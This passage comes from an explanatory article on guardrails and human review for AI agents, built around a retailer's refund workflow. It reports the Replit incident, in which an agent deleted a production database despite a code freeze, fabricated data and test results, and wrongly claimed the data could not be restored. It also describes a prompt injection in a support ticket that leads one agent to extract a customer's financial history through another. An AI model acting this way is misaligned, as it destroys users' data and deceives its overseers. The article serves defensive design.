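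Reviewers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the costs used earlier for the retailer's emails, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of violations would never be worth $2 a review.

The retailer's staff might do much better than the testers, who had no customers or money of their own at stake and received the dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. An employee who receives only flagged refunds, each with the reason for the flag, has an easier job. Anthropic doesn't report how long the testers took, so it's unclear whether slower reviewers caught more. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, so the 89% could reflect an overcautious classifier.

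Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A language model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

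Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The retailer can test whether its own reviewers have also stopped checking by occasionally adding invented $4,000 refunds to the queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many they approve.

### An approval for a record that has changed

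A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong action if the record changes while a request is waiting for approval. For example, an AI agent requests a $40 refund, and an employee issues the same refund by phone before the reviewer sees the request. The request still shows the old figures, so the reviewer approves it and the customer receives $80.

Even if the workflow rereads the order just before paying, as suggested earlier, the colleague could still change the order between the reading and the payment. A conditional write closes this gap. The workflow saves the order's version number, say 7, with the request, and the database raises the number whenever someone changes the order. After the approval, the database reserves the refund only if the version is still 7. The phone refund has raised it to 8, so the write fails and the workflow sends the manager a new request with the current figures.

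This works only if the phone refund goes through the same database. If colleagues can refund customers directly from the payment service's website, the order record stays at version 7 and the workflow issues a second refund.

Checking the version of the whole order can also be too strict, because a corrected delivery address would cancel the approval of a refund. If the order changes often, the manager might have to approve the same $40 refund three times, which encourages clicking without reading. It is better to compare only the facts the decision depended on, such as the order total, the amount already refunded and the payment method. One of those facts may lie outside the order. If the customer has since written that the kettle works after all, the refund is no longer due even though the order hasn't changed, so a new message should also cancel the approval.

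Reviewers should approve the exact text of an email. When a paused agent resumes, the model may rewrite the reply and add a promise that nobody approved. To prevent this, the workflow can save the approved draft and have the email tool send that copy. Approving a plan gives less control because a plan such as "refund the customer" doesn't specify an amount. The refund still needs its own check when the agent proposes it.

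### A queue that nobody answers

In the earlier example, the retailer's detector flagged 244 outputs a day, and each took three minutes to review. Two employees who each spend six hours a day on reviews can handle 240. The queue therefore grows by four items a day, too few to notice in the first week. After 250 working days it contains 1,000 items, and a new complaint waits more than four working days. If one employee is ill for a day, the queue grows by 124 that day, and the team has no spare time to clear the backlog.

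Approving queued items in bulk turns the review into a formality. If the retailer instead gives each request a deadline, it has to decide what happens when the deadline passes. If the workflow approves the action automatically, the guardrail fails open whenever staff are busy, and an attacker could exploit this by sending enough suspicious messages to fill the queue. If the workflow rejects the action, honest customers wait for days and then receive nothing.

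The retailer can choose a different outcome for each action. When the deadline for an email passes, the workflow can send a fixed acknowledgement. It can leave a refund unpaid and pass it to a second, named employee. It can add a case note to the CRM with only the order number and the words "awaiting review", so a colleague who takes the customer's call knows the case exists.

Someone also has to be responsible for the queue. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% of respondents at companies that had deployed AI quickly said it had caused confusion about who owned a decision. EY's criteria for effective oversight include authority and a tested exception process, but only one in five organisations in the Grant Thornton survey had tested a plan for AI failures. The retailer can test its queue by adding an invented request on a Friday evening and recording when someone answers it.

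### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

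The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it could not restore the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. The accounts differ on the method, but both show that an agent's claims about what can be repaired are unreliable. If the retailer's agent reports that a refund is irreversible, an employee should check with the payment service.

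Rolling back to an earlier point can remove good work done since then, like the colleague's $10 for postage in the earlier example. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback covers the user's own edits as well as the agent's, along with database changes and the conversation.

A detector that scans text for card numbers or insults would not have caught the command to delete the database. A rule that checked each command before it ran could have blocked any deletion in the production database. The freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Removing the agent's permission to change live data would have been safer still, because no rule would then have to recognise every harmful command.

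Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones. He also promised better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. NDTV reported that he offered Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

Wang and colleagues give two explanations of the incident. In one passage, they trace it to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. In another, they use it as an example of permissions that accumulate as users keep approving more. These causes need different remedies. Masad's decision to separate the databases fits the first explanation. The available accounts don't describe a series of approvals that would support the second.

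Human approval of each command might also have prevented the deletion, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they received. The retailer's equivalent of Replit's solution is to develop the agent on a test copy of the CRM whose password doesn't work on the real one.

### Faulty identity checks and excessive permissions

BodySnatcher, a weakness that the security company AppOmni found in ServiceNow's business software, could allow the wrong person to give orders to an AI agent. *AI in CRM*, a destinationCRM article by an AppOmni marketing director, explains that, more generally, some connections between chat tools and AI agents identify a user by little more than an email address and a shared key that never changes. An attacker who obtained both could pose as a supervisor without a password or a second login code, and instruct the agent to create accounts, change settings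 or export customer files.

The article describes what an attacker could do and does not report damage to a particular company. An administrator could delete the false accounts and restore the settings, but nobody could recall the exported files.

A detector that looked for attacks in the text would probably pass "Export the customer list for March", since a real supervisor might write the same sentence. The software needs to verify who sent the request before the agent reads it. Escalation can fail for the same reason. If the agent asks for approval in the same chat, the impostor receives the question and approves the export. The retailer should send approval requests through a separate system that requires its own login.

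A detector for personal data could still have stopped the export from leaving the company if it had examined the file. But a real supervisor sometimes needs such a file, so the detector would either block legitimate work or depend on the requester's identity, which the identity check had gotten wrong.

The article also describes a weakness that an attacker can exploit through text. The attacker submits a support ticket with instructions hidden in its description. A basic agent reads the ticket to summarise it, follows the instructions and requests help from a more powerful agent. The second agent treats the first as trusted and returns a customer's financial history, which the attacker should not be able to access.

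An injection detector could examine the ticket before the basic agent reads it, but given the detection rates in the earlier tests, it could easily miss the attack. A rule applied when the basic agent asks the powerful agent for data would be more dependable. Summarising a ticket about a kettle doesn't require anyone's financial history, so the powerful agent should refuse the request whatever the ticket contains. The retailer can enforce this by passing the original task's permissions along with the request, so that the basic agent never gains access by asking another agent for help. A check on the final reply could still keep the data from the attacker, but only after the basic agent had already received them.

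### Three actions that Anthropic stopped

Blocked actions are rarely made public, but Anthropic published three from inside the company as part of its case for auto mode. For each one, the table adds what an employee could probably have repaired if the action had run.

| What the agent tried to do | What could have been repaired | What a check had to compare |
|---|---|---|
| After an upload to an internal drive failed, publish the same report on a public website | Someone could remove the page, but not copies that others had made | The intended and actual destinations |
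| Stop processes across about 2,000 units of running software and delete others, ending training jobs on hundreds of processors | Staff could restart the jobs, but would lose any unsaved work | The scale of the action and the task |
| Grant a role with full administrative control when asked for read-only access to billing | An administrator could withdraw the role, but not undo everything its holder had done with it | The requested and granted permissions |

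The first case resembles the one in which the retailer's email tool fails and the agent tries text messages instead. The report was the same at both destinations, so a detector that examined only its text would have given the same result for each. In the third case, the agent had permission to grant roles, and the mistake could be seen only by comparing what it did with the request.

In each case the agent then found a safer method or asked the user. But the vendor chose these examples from its own product, and they do not show how many similar actions the classifier allowed.

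### Why incident counts can mislead

In EY's December survey, 99% of organisations reported at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year. The figure includes wrong actions that a control blocked before they had any effect, and EY did not measure severity. A retailer whose guardrail stopped one bad refund would therefore count the same as one that paid out thousands of dollars by mistake.

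Reported incident rates are lower in surveys with narrower questions. In a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, nearly half of respondents reported an incident in which AI took unapproved actions, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026). Neely reports that 36% of respondents in EY's September survey had experienced an AI incident with material negative effects.

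Better monitoring can also make a company look worse. Suppose two retailers each make 50 wrong refunds a month. One keeps good records and finds 45, while the other finds only the five that customers mention. In a survey, the first would report nine times as many incidents as the second. In EY's September survey, 26% of respondents said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems, so they could hardly report what those agents did.

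EY's December survey offers some evidence on prevention. Among organisations where an agent had taken a wrong action, 77% of those that could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most of their agents had stopped every such action in time, compared with 62% of the others. But only 6% of the sample, or about 105 organisations, had all three abilities, and they assessed their own controls and results. EY acknowledges that this doesn't prove the controls caused the difference. Companies with careful staff may have both better controls and fewer serious errors.

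The published incidents can't settle the question either. The reports on Replit don't include the number of sessions in which its agent left the database alone, and the article on BodySnatcher doesn't include the number of companies that had a safer connection. A guardrail that works leaves at most an entry in a private log. The retailer can fill this gap for its own workflow by recording how many actions its agent proposes, having an employee confirm whether each block was correct, and checking a random sample of the actions that went through.
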